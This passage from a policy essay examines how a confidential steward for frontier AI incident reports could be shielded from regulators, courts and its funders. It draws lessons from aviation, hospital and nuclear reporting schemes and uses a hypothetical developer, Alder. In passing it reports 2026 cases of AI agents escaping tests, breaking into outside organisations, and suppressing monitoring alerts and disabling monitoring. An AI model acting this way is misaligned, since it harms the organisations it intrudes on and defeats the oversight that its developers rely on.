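A mutual would have no outside shareholders, and its members could write the firewall into its rules. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that developers could lend it engineers, as nuclear companies do, which would help with insurers' lack of expertise. Trout adds that the McCarran-Ferguson Act protects insurers from much of federal antitrust law unless they organise a boycott. That could make a mutual legally safer than the Forum for some kinds of cooperation, although swapping details of unreleased models might not count as the business of insurance.

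But common ownership does not remove the premium conflict, because the members would be paying one another's claims. If Alder had a near miss, the other five would have a reason to argue for raising its premium and, after an accident, to dispute its claim. Unlike a commercial insurer, they would also be Alder's competitors. Charging every member the same premium would end the argument over Alder's share, but the most careful developer would then pay as much as the most careless.

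The nuclear industry's division of labour suggests a better use for a mutual. It could require its members to report to a separate steward. Each year the steward would tell the mutual only whether Alder had a working reporting procedure and had answered analysts' questions. Alder could lose its discount for refusing to cooperate, but not for describing the open connection. The steward would still be unable to tell whether Alder had left something out, so the mutual would need auditors to compare a sample of Alder's test records with the events it had reported. The auditors would have to answer to the steward, because otherwise the people setting Alder's premium could learn what was in the reports.

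## How far the steward must stand from regulators and courts

An insurer that read Alder's report could raise Alder's premium, a regulator could fine Alder, and a court could give the report to people suing it. Supporters of a distant steward argue that no sensible company will confide in anyone who can do these things or whom the law can force to pass the report on. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper, recommended a safe harbour because developers are reluctant to disclose information that may increase their legal exposure.

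Critics answer that a voluntary, confidential scheme lets companies choose what everyone else finds out. The events of 2026 support them. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), AI firms often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), an earlier version of the national-security plan with the 24-hour deadline, would make reporting a legal duty and class frontier AI as "security-critical", along with civil nuclear power and aviation.

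Aviation offers something to both sides, because American pilots have had a confidential reporting scheme and a regulator that punishes them for 50 years.

### How NASA came to hold pilots' reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain ridge in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early because they misunderstood what their clearance from air traffic control allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

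In May 1975 the FAA started a programme to collect near misses like United's from the whole industry. It promised limited immunity to people who reported, but few did, because the agency collecting the reports could also suspend pilots' licences. That August the FAA agreed that NASA would receive and analyse the reports instead, and NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. NASA had researchers who understood pilots' errors, and it had no power to punish anyone. The FAA has paid for most of the system ever since.

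A pilot, controller or mechanic who files a report puts their name and telephone number on a detachable strip so that NASA's analysts can call with questions. The analysts then date-stamp the strip and send it back without keeping a copy, so nobody can later obtain the name from NASA. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* contrasts this with the SAFE draft, under which reports would go to the alliance itself and de-identification is still only a design principle.

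The returned strip also helps the pilot, because it proves when they reported. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as radar, it can still record the violation. But it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot meets these conditions:

- The pilot reported within ten days of the event, or of becoming aware of the violation.
- The violation was inadvertent, and it did not involve a crime or an accident or show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
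- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

A federal regulation separately forbids the FAA from using the reports for enforcement. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board without removing the names, and the FAA receives both kinds.

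NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days. In the years just before the pandemic it received around 100,000 a year, and the total has passed two million. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

### What the aviation case can prove

The 1976 move from the FAA to NASA is fairly good evidence that distance from the regulator matters. The FAA had already offered immunity in 1975, so immunity alone does not explain why pilots confided in NASA but not the FAA. But this was one change in one industry, with no comparison group. NASA also had an advisory committee that included pilots' and controllers' organisations, and pilots had less than a year to come to trust the FAA's scheme.

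The later growth is much weaker evidence that pilots trusted NASA. Monthly reports increased about twentyfold while US airline departures roughly doubled, so more flying explains only a small part of the increase. Filing also became easier when it moved online. From the late 1990s, many airlines set up internal reporting programmes and forwarded copies of the reports to NASA, which would have raised NASA's total even if pilots trusted it no more than before. Throughout, immunity gave pilots a selfish reason to file.

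Promises of immunity have also encouraged reporting when the regulator was directly involved. In 1968 the FAA collected reports of near collisions in the air under a temporary promise not to punish anyone who came forward. It received more than 2,000 that year, and reporting fell after the promise ended. In the airlines' internal Aviation Safety Action Programs, an FAA inspector sits on the committee that reviews each report, alongside the airline and usually the union. Pilots still use these programmes because the FAA has agreed to forgo penalties for reports the committee accepts.

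A 2001 Danish law required aviation staff to report incidents to the civil aviation authority, protected them from punishment if they did, and made it an offence for officials to reveal their identities. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the law and more than 900 in its first year, according to Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*. Many of the new reports presumably concerned minor events that nobody would have filed before. Even so, the reports went to a regulator, and the duty to report did not stop controllers from being candid.

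The FAA and the Danish authority could make these promises because they controlled the penalties that pilots and controllers feared most, such as the loss of a pilot's licence. No single agency controls all the penalties that frontier developers fear. Alder, for example, risks fines, lawsuits, lost contracts and a fall in its share price.

### The Patient Safety Act

American hospitals are more like Alder in this respect, because patients and their families can sue them for large sums. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in US hospitals and called for confidential reporting. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005.

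Under the act, a hospital can send reports and analyses of errors to a patient safety organisation, a body that the federal government lists for this purpose. The material is then legally privileged. With narrow exceptions, litigants cannot subpoena it or use it in evidence, agencies cannot release it under freedom-of-information law, and regulators cannot use it to discipline a doctor. One exception covers criminal cases, but a judge must first examine the material privately and find that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere.

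The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. A patient's medical record stays available to the patient's lawyer even if the hospital sends a copy to a patient safety organisation. If the same rule applied to Alder, a court could still obtain the logs showing the open connection, but what the engineer told the analyst about the manager would be protected. This answers part of the critics' objection, because Alder could not hide evidence by reporting it.

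Congress and the health department also restricted who could hold the reports. The 2008 federal rule lists the bodies below. A "component" is a separate unit of a larger organisation.

| Excluded body | Can it set up a component to do the job? | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Health insurers, and anything they own, manage or control | No | An insurer of frontier developers |
| Bodies that accredit or license healthcare providers | Yes, under extra restrictions | The planned Standards Authority, if it certified developers |
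| Bodies that oversee or enforce healthcare law | Yes, under extra restrictions | The EU AI Office |
| Agents of those enforcement bodies | Yes, under extra restrictions | A contractor that investigates for a regulator |
| Operators of reporting systems that the law requires providers to use | Yes, under extra restrictions | California's Office of Emergency Services |

The extra restrictions bar the component from sharing staff with its parent, and bar the parent from requiring or inducing hospitals to report to the component. If AI law had the same rules, the European Commission could house a steward only if no one worked for both the steward and the AI Office.

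The list doesn't exclude organisations that hospitals own, and hospital chains and associations run many of the listed bodies. Each body must still have contracts with more than one provider and disclose certain ties to them. Congress was evidently more worried about enforcers and insurers than about reporters running their own steward. By that reasoning, the Frontier Model Forum would be eligible and an insurer would not.

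The health department's inspector general surveyed hospitals and reported in 2019 that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Nearly all of those found it valuable, and 80% said its feedback had helped prevent later harm. But these hospitals were judging a service they had chosen, and there is no reliable national count from before the act to show whether reporting grew. The Affordable Care Act also gave larger hospitals a reason to join. Insurers on its marketplaces could contract with them only if they met patient safety requirements, and working with one of these organisations was one way to qualify. A national database meant to combine the reports published its first findings only in 2019, though Congress had passed the patient safety act in 2005.

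In 2012 an Illinois appeals court upheld the privilege against a regulator. The state's professional licensing department had subpoenaed Walgreens' reports of medication errors by three pharmacists, and the court ruled that Walgreens could keep them confidential. The privilege has been weaker where another law required the same document. In 2014 Kentucky's supreme court refused to protect incident reports that state rules obliged hospitals to keep, and Florida's supreme court ruled similarly in 2017. In 2024 a federal appeals court read the privilege more broadly, ruling in a case about the Florida hospital group BayCare that a document could be privileged even if the hospital also used it for other purposes.

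Hospitals therefore spent more than a decade finding out which of their documents the act protected. An AI statute could settle some of these questions in advance, especially how the privilege applies when California or the EU requires a report about the same event.

### Freedom-of-information requests and subpoenas

Without such a statute, the risk to Alder depends partly on whether the steward is part of the government. Freedom-of-information law is less of a threat than companies sometimes assume. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a public-interest group sought safety reports that INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body, had voluntarily given to the nuclear regulator. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the regulator could withhold commercial information of a kind that the provider would not normally release. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*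 (2019), the Supreme Court also read the exemption for such information broadly, holding that a company doesn't have to prove that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm.

Alder's report would probably qualify, especially if the agency had promised in writing to keep it private. But the INPO dispute lasted about eight years, and an agency can also choose to release data under political pressure, as NASA did in 2007. It had surveyed about 24,000 airline pilots on safety problems and refused to give the Associated Press the results, partly because they might damage public confidence in airlines. After an outcry in Congress, NASA's administrator promised to release what he could, and the agency published an edited version on New Year's Eve. NASA had kept the survey separate from its confidential reporting system, and the data it released did not name pilots. An AI steward inside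 government could face the same demand, and its data would be much harder to edit safely.

A private steward avoids most freedom-of-information requests but not subpoenas. A promise of confidentiality does not create a legal privilege, as Boston College found when British police sought its interviews. Courts have been reluctant to create a new privilege for safety work. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman sought the minutes of a cruise ship's safety committee. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled that routine safety reviews before an accident were not privileged, reasoning that companies already have good reason to conduct them. That court covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

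Federal judges have disagreed about whether to protect reports made to airlines' internal programmes. After an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a judge in Florida protected the reports that pilots had filed. A judge in Kentucky refused to do so after a Comair jet crashed in Lexington in 2006, noting that Congress had not created such a privilege.

NASA's practice of keeping nothing that identifies the reporter would help only a little. Returning the identifying strip to the pilot works because the rest of the report rarely identifies the pilot, which is not true of Alder's report. A steward could destroy Alder's original report once its analysts had finished, but only on a fixed schedule. If it destroyed the report after learning that a lawsuit was likely, a court could treat that as tampering with evidence. A request for the report that arrived during the analysis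 would still succeed.

### Washington, Brussels and California

In 2026 the US government first threatened developers that did not report, then offered leniency to those that did. The Super Intelligence Force's warning of 9 October did not specify the consequences of disobeying it, and legal experts doubted whether existing cybersecurity and product-liability law was strong enough to support federal action over AI agents' actions, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

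Five weeks later the Force changed its approach. At a meeting on 12 November, its officials advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, to encourage AI companies to report critical incidents. They thought the old standards for acting on cyber incidents might be outdated and have a "chilling effect" on information sharing (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). Eastland's account relies on one unnamed official. Reuters, citing a statement about the same meeting, described the legal relief as an option for critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies. If Reuters' description is complete, a bank attacked by an AI agent could get protection while the agent's developer got none.

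A memo dated 7 December tells federal agencies to spend 12 months encouraging companies to share cyber threats voluntarily, including incidents that no law requires them to disclose, according to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*. Agencies are to review their rules and propose ways to reduce liability, and companies remain responsible for fixing what they report. The memo could cover some near misses, but it does not itself reduce liability. Alder also would not know whether an agency could act on a report from month three after the 12 months ended.

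Companies cannot count on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 either, which shields those that share signs of an attack with the government. Reuters reported in November that the act would expire in December, while Stan wrote that its protections had already lapsed in January.

The administration cannot speak for the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies over the summer's breaches and could open them in December or January. The AI Office had first asked the companies for information because it judged the documents they had disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission says it is still assessing their replies. The AI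 Act exempts research, so it may not cover the tests in which the agents escaped.

Anthropic's case is more worrying than OpenAI's for people who want companies to disclose incidents. OpenAI came forward after Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, whereas Anthropic found its cases by searching its own records and then published them. Other companies could conclude that it is safer not to search. But the break-ins harmed real organisations, and a law that excused Anthropic because it disclosed them would leave those organisations with less protection than they have now.

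Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act also lets EU regulators share information with their American counterparts, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. A developer that trusted the AI Office but not the Pentagon would have to consider both before reporting. LawAI sees a risk of underreporting too, citing a May incident involving RubyGems, which distributes open-source software, and the June breach of the Australian health portal.

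California Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in and now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state's lawsuit of 16 November alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its conduct is a public nuisance. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices at issue.

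*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two of OpenAI's own disclosures that the state's complaint uses against it. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers could learn a great deal from both disclosures. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its technical and independent reports as evidence of openness.

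A confidential steward would not have protected OpenAI from the lawsuit, because OpenAI published the findings itself. The lawsuit is still a warning to Alder about what a plaintiff could do with a confidential report. It also gives critics their best reply. Bonta says that nobody knows the full extent of OpenAI's violations because the company has not been transparent enough, and a state that could never see developers' reports would have to trust developers to disclose their own violations.

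### A model of the decision to report

A simple model shows how much distance a steward needs. Suppose that:

- *B* is the benefit to Alder of reporting, such as advice from the steward and warnings based on other developers' reports;
- *p* is the chance that the report will reach someone who can punish Alder;
- *L* is the penalty Alder would then expect, including fines, damages and legal costs.

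Alder reports if *B* > *p* × *L*. Distance from enforcement lowers *p*, and immunity lowers *L*. The figures below are invented, with *B* set at $1 million.

| Arrangement | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | Does Alder report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator holds reports, no immunity | 20% | $50 million | $10 million | No |
| Separate steward, no immunity | 4% | $50 million | $2 million | No |
| Regulator holds reports, broad immunity | 20% | $10 million | $2 million | No |
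| Separate steward, broad immunity | 4% | $10 million | $0.4 million | Yes |

In the model, cutting the chance of exposure to a fifth has the same effect as cutting the penalty to a fifth, so distance and immunity can substitute for each other. Distance alone would be enough if it brought the chance of exposure below 2%, as would immunity alone if it brought the penalty below $5 million. Denmark could leave the reports with a regulator because its law in effect brought a controller's penalty close to zero.

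For AI, immunity can only partly substitute for distance, because it has to come from everyone who could impose a penalty. Suppose Alder's $50 million consists of $15 million from federal agencies, $15 million from the EU, and $20 million from American states and private plaintiffs. If federal agencies gave complete immunity, *L* would still be $35 million, and the highest chance of exposure that Alder could accept would rise only from 2% to about 2.9%. The White House's advice therefore does little to reduce the distance a steward needs, even if every agency follows it.

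The promise also has to last. If Alder thinks there is an even chance that a later administration or a court will set aside broad immunity, the expected penalty is halfway between $10 million and $50 million, or $30 million. At a 4% chance of exposure, reporting would have an expected cost of $1.2 million, and Alder would stay silent. After the Force's change of mind between October and November, an even chance doesn't seem too pessimistic. Distance can last longer, because no later government can read a record that the steward has lawfully destroyed.

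The model so far includes no penalty for concealment. With one added, Alder reports if *B* + *q* × *F* > *p* × *L*, where *q* is the chance that the event comes out anyway and *F* is the extra penalty for having concealed it. For pilots, *q* can be high. Tamuz found in *The Impact of Computer Surveillance on Air Safety Reporting* (1987) that reports to NASA increased after the FAA installed software that automatically detected when aircraft flew too close together. Pilots who expected the FAA to find out had more reason to obtain the waiver.

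*q* is much lower for Alder's open connection, which nobody outside the company saw. If it is 2% and the penalty for concealment is $20 million, Alder's expected cost of staying silent is only $400,000.

Developers don't make decisions this neatly, and nobody knows the true values. Alder's lawyers might give far more weight to one disastrous lawsuit than its average cost would justify, in which case the steward would have to stand further from regulators and courts. Alder's managers might also report because they want the industry to be safe, a motive the model omits unless *B* includes it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests increasing *B* with something like a bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. The bond would have to be large to affect the decisions of a company of Alder's size.

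### Mandatory reports with a safe harbour

GovAI proposes a combination close to the Danish law. Its September brief proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use, and piloting a safe harbour to encourage early and candid reports. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases, and developers would have to preserve specified data. These measures address the criticism that voluntary schemes let companies choose what others know.

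In the model, a duty to report raises *F*, the penalty for concealment, but this achieves little unless *q*, the chance of discovery, also rises. If auditing a sample of Alder's test records raised that chance from 2% to 20%, the expected cost of silence would rise from $400,000 to $4 million. Alder would then report even to a separate steward that offered no immunity. But a company facing a large fine for a missed report may send hundreds of trivial ones, or describe each event in as few words as the law allows.

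A mandate could also weaken the steward. The hospital cases in Kentucky and Florida suggest that a document required by law may lose its privilege, and the patient safety rule excludes bodies that operate mandatory reporting systems. If Alder had to send its whole account of the open connection to a government office, the engineer's remark about the manager would either go into an unprotected document or never be written down.

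Legislators could avoid this by requiring two reports. Alder would send a short notice to a public authority stating that a test environment had been open to the internet for nine days, that no agent had used the connection, and that Alder had closed it. Alder would send the fuller account, with the interviews and the explanation of why nobody noticed, to a steward under a statutory privilege. Alder would keep the logs. GovAI's preservation rule would prevent it from deleting them, and a court could still order it to produce them.

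Enforcers would learn from the short notice that something had happened, so Alder would need some protection from penalties to write it honestly. A safe harbour could cover inadvertent near misses that a developer reported on time and fixed. As in aviation, it should exclude crimes and deliberate violations. It should also exclude events that harmed outsiders, because the victims need a remedy and will often find out anyway. A trial could test whether developers send more notices and write them more candidly, but they would need a guarantee that reports made during the trial would stay protected after it ended.

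Under this arrangement the steward could be part of government. No agency should be able to read identifiable reports if it can punish a developer or shares staff or files with an agency that can. A statute should also keep those reports out of court except in serious criminal cases. A NIST centre could meet that standard if Congress separated it from the rest of the Commerce Department and from the White House. Until Congress acts, a private steward with short retention periods is the safer choice for Alder, although it could still be subpoenaed.

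## Who pays the steward, and whether payment captures it

A private steward would need funding, and the richest organisations with an interest in its work are the developers whose mistakes it would study. A steward that depended on their money might treat them leniently even if no one asked it to. Economists and political scientists call this problem capture, and have argued for half a century about how common it is and how to prove it.

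### From Stigler to Carpenter and Moss

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He thought industries want four things from the state: subsidies, help against substitute products, fixed prices, and barriers to new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

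Stigler also compared American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. States tended to set lower limits where railway journeys were short and trucks therefore threatened the railways most. Stigler's article became the standard reference for regulatory capture, although it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

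The truck limits fit Stigler's theory, but a rule can suit an industry without the industry having caused it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore set a stricter test. They define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should first describe the public interest specifically enough to be proved wrong. The accuser should then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended the shift and did enough to cause a good part of it.

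Capture also comes in degrees. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced the whole agency. A weakly captured agency still does some good, but less than it could. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured to some degree and that strong capture is much rarer.

They are strict about evidence partly because Stigler's followers often went straight from alleging capture to demanding deregulation. The designers of a new steward have an easier decision. A rule against analysts owning shares in developers is a small burden, so the designers can adopt it without first proving capture.

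### The kind of capture a steward should fear

A steward that holds reports and cannot punish anyone can offer few of the favours that Stigler's industries wanted. It cannot pay subsidies, keep out competitors or fix prices. A developer would mostly want it to publish less. Alder might ask it to soften a notice, delay it until after a product launch, or leave out that a manager had let the test continue. These requests would leave evidence, and a steward that kept agreeing to them could fail Carpenter and Moss's test.

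A shared outlook leaves much less evidence. In the same book, James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. Nolan McCarty adds in his chapter that regulators of a complicated industry may depend on that industry for the expertise to understand it. An AI steward would face both problems acutely, since it would hire from the same small profession as the developers.

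Suppose the analyst who handles Alder's report used to work at a rival, where test environments were often open to the internet for a few days. The analyst honestly regards the open connection as a minor slip and writes a short reminder about network settings. Alder did not ask for this, so there is no capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, but the other developers still get a poor warning. This kind of sincere misjudgment is probably a greater danger to a steward than an improper request from a payer, and a strict test for capture would miss it.

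Carpenter and Moss also discuss a letter that suggests how a compliant steward could do harm. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" while the supervision was almost entirely nominal. Carpenter and Moss note that the letter is one interested man's prediction and does not prove that the commission obeyed the railways. But if legislators dropped a reporting law because they believed a steward was dealing with the problem, and the steward was publishing only mild reminders, the public might be better off without the steward.

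### What nuclear operators pay for

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best test case for a steward paid by those who report to it. American nuclear utilities founded it in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. It inspects their plants, collects their reports of equipment failures and human errors, and passes on the lessons.

INPO says in a report by the NRC that its budget is about $110 million, mostly from members' dues. ProPublica's *Institute Of Nuclear Power Operations* lists its 2024 revenue as $118.4 million, 94.8% of it classified as contributions. Utility chief executives sit on INPO's board, which approves the dues each year and bases them on how many sites and reactors each member has. INPO has 22 members, down from the 27 listed in an earlier edition of the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. The largest, Constellation Energy, runs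 about a fifth of the country's reactors, so it presumably pays about the same share as one of six equal AI developers would. Utility employees on loan for 18 to 24 months make up about a third of INPO's technical staff.

There is some evidence that INPO resists capture, even though its board, budget and staff ought to make that difficult. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, that the chief executives on the board "expect us to be demanding of their performance". Place would be expected to say that, but INPO's procedures give it some support. Inspection teams usually have about 20 members, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*, and INPO scores each plant from 1 to 5. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power* describes an annual conference where the chief executives see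 the plants ranked from best to worst in a closed session. A chief executive whose plant ranks near the bottom then has to face colleagues whose own plants could suffer if it had an accident. If a utility still doesn't act, INPO can go to the utility's board of directors and eventually suspend its membership.

This pressure took time to build. According to slides that CSIS, a Washington think tank, posted in 2011, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that gave INPO more authority.

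INPO's dues are also less voluntary than they look. Every organisation licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has remained a member. A utility that left would have to explain itself to the industry's mutual insurer, which uses INPO's evaluations, and to the NRC, which accepts INPO's accreditation programme as a way of meeting the agency's training rule. A plant's owner therefore can't easily stop paying because of a bad score. An AI developer could leave a voluntary steward far more easily.

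INPO is candid with its members, but the public sees very little of what it tells them. People who live near a plant do not learn the score INPO gives it. Members must keep INPO's reports within their organisations and are supposed to keep them out of lawsuits. However, if INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules without reporting it, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out.

### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

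In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric, and called the problems "longstanding". The *Peach Bottom chronology* of Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, reports this finding and also records that an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls in 1985. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the company that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and blamed its corporate management. Philadelphia Electric's president soon resigned and its chairman retired early. The plant began to restart in 1989.

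INPO recognised the trouble more than two years before the shutdown and told the company, so the company's dues evidently did not soften the diagnosis. But two years of private warnings did not fix the problems, and INPO's criticism had much more effect after the regulator closed the plant. A steward for AI that could only analyse reports would have even less influence over a stubborn developer.

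INPO's inspections missed years of corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the high-pressure cooling water. INPO began special reviews of such leaks in 2003 and issued its *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* in November 2004.

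The NRC also missed the corrosion, even though utilities cannot stop paying it, so the dues may not be to blame. By law, the companies the NRC licenses pay fees that cover most of its budget. The NRC's inspector general found that its staff had let the owner postpone an inspection largely to spare the company the cost. The owner had also misled the NRC about the lid's condition, and agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million.

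There seems to be no public evidence that the owner asked INPO to overlook anything. The NRC had regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, and if INPO's inspectors thought so too, they may not have looked hard enough for problems. This would be closer to the shared outlook Kwak describes than to silence in return for payment, and changing INPO's funding would not have fixed it.

### How much credit INPO deserves

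American nuclear plants have become more reliable since 1979. INPO reports far fewer unplanned shutdowns and a median capability factor (roughly, the share of its maximum output a plant can deliver) above 93%. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the first detailed study of the change, treats it as a surprising success for self-regulation.

Other changes may also explain some of the improvement. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. In the late 1990s, state electricity reforms moved many plants to owners that earned more when the reactors kept running. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety at these plants did not get worse and on some measures improved. Every operator joined INPO, so there is no comparison group, and because the scores are secret, outsiders cannot check whether low scores predicted later trouble. INPO probably helped a good deal, but nobody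 can say how much of the improvement it caused.

The American Petroleum Institute wrote the US oil industry's safety standards and was also its main lobbyist. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, an industry representative told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling that the standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every company could already meet (*Changing Business as Usual*, 2011). From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both.

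Both institutes depend on their industry's support, but INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, so it can set a demanding standard without undermining any lobbying of its own against new laws. An AI steward should also be barred from lobbying for its industry, whoever pays for it.

### One company's accident

Nuclear operators put up with INPO because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, which is what Rees's title refers to. INPO also had the backing of the NRC, which could close a plant. The oil spill commission accepted this explanation. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission's conclusion that an industry's reputation may "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members".

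AI developers are in this position only to a limited extent. The Super Intelligence Force warned all of them after Anthropic disclosed its visa applications, and an AI disaster that killed many people could bring strict rules for the whole industry. But after the summer of 2026, California sued only OpenAI. One developer's accident may also bring its rivals customers, because a business that loses confidence in OpenAI can move its work to Claude or Gemini fairly quickly, whereas an American household in 1979 generally could not choose another electricity company. No US agency licenses frontier developers, so none can do to OpenAI what the NRC did to Philadelphia Electric.

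In the nuclear industry itself, competition seems to make sharing slower and narrower without ending it. Start-ups with new reactor designs compete for investors and guard their intellectual property. Place told Gallier that INPO was drawing up non-disclosure agreements with some of them just so that they could talk, and had had little contact with others. In July 2026 TerraPower became the first to join, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. The established utilities, some of which now compete with one another, still share their operating experience but not data about power markets.

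Peer pressure and regulatory backing keep INPO's members paying, but an AI steward can't count on either. If it charged dues, developers would have much less reason to keep paying after a notice they disliked.

### Five ways to raise $10 million

Suppose a steward costs $10 million a year and the six developers would split any dues or levy equally. The table compares five ways of raising the money. The figures are invented.

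| Funding | Source | Budget lost if one payer withdraws | Main source of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member dues | Six developers, $1.67 million each | 17% | Any developer |
| Government contract | One agency, $10 million | 100% | The agency |
| Compulsory levy | Six developers, $1.67 million each | None, because no payer can withdraw | The legislature |
| Endowment | $250 million fund, spending 4% a year | None | The founding donors, at the start |
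| Mixed | $4 million levy, $3 million from government, $3 million from foundations | 30% if the government or the foundations withdraw | Government and foundations |

If Alder left, the steward would lose $1.67 million, or 17% of its funding. That is less than it would lose if a sole government sponsor withdrew, and the CVE scare showed that such a sponsor can cause a crisis without meaning to. But at $250,000 for each analyst, $1.67 million pays for six or seven people, and Alder would hardly notice the saving. If Alder mentioned that it was reviewing its membership in the same week that it commented on a draft notice, the director would understand that the money might depend on how the steward responded to the comment.

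The other five developers could replace the money by paying $2 million each, but they might leave too, because a company that stopped paying would still receive urgent warnings, the most valuable thing the steward produces. Each departure would raise the price for those still paying.

A levy could raise the same $1.67 million from the same six companies, but Alder would owe its share even if it disliked a notice, and the collector could sue if Alder refused to pay. If Alder stopped developing frontier models, the law could divide its share among the other five. Under a levy, the director could publish the blunt version without putting salaries at risk.

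The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body that writes the rules for American company accounts, relied partly on voluntary contributions from accounting firms and companies until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced them with a compulsory fee on public companies. In 1994, the board had given up a plan to make companies count employees' stock options as an expense, after heavy lobbying and a Senate vote of 88 to 9 against the idea. It adopted the rule in 2004. The fee only partly explains the reversal, because the collapse of Enron had also changed opinion about company accounts. Companies that have to pay the fee can still appeal to the legislature, and in 2004 the House of Representatives voted to block much of the rule, although the Senate did not follow.

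Alder could also pay a levy in full and still report nothing, unless the law required reports too. And a levy needs a statute. A private steward could probably receive the money, since in 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy fund that carriers must pay into and a private company administers. But a government agency oversees that company, and an AI steward would have to accept similar oversight from an agency that had no say over its findings.

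An endowment would give the steward the most freedom once it had the money. Six developers could create the $250 million fund with a single payment of about $42 million each, and none could then threaten to withdraw funding. If donors paid instead, any ties they had to developers would matter most when they chose the first board. Investments can fall, however, and a 20% loss would cut the annual budget to $8 million. An endowment would also leave nobody able to cut off funding if the steward neglected its work.

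Mixed funding works best when the payers want different things. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has traditionally taken about half its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from makers of vehicles and engines. In the late 1990s, industry critics disputed two studies linking fine particles to early deaths. The institute paid an independent team to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 it confirmed the main findings, which supported stricter rules. Each side would have noticed if the institute had favoured the other. A steward funded by AI developers and government would lose this protection if a near miss embarrassed both a developer and the agency using its model.

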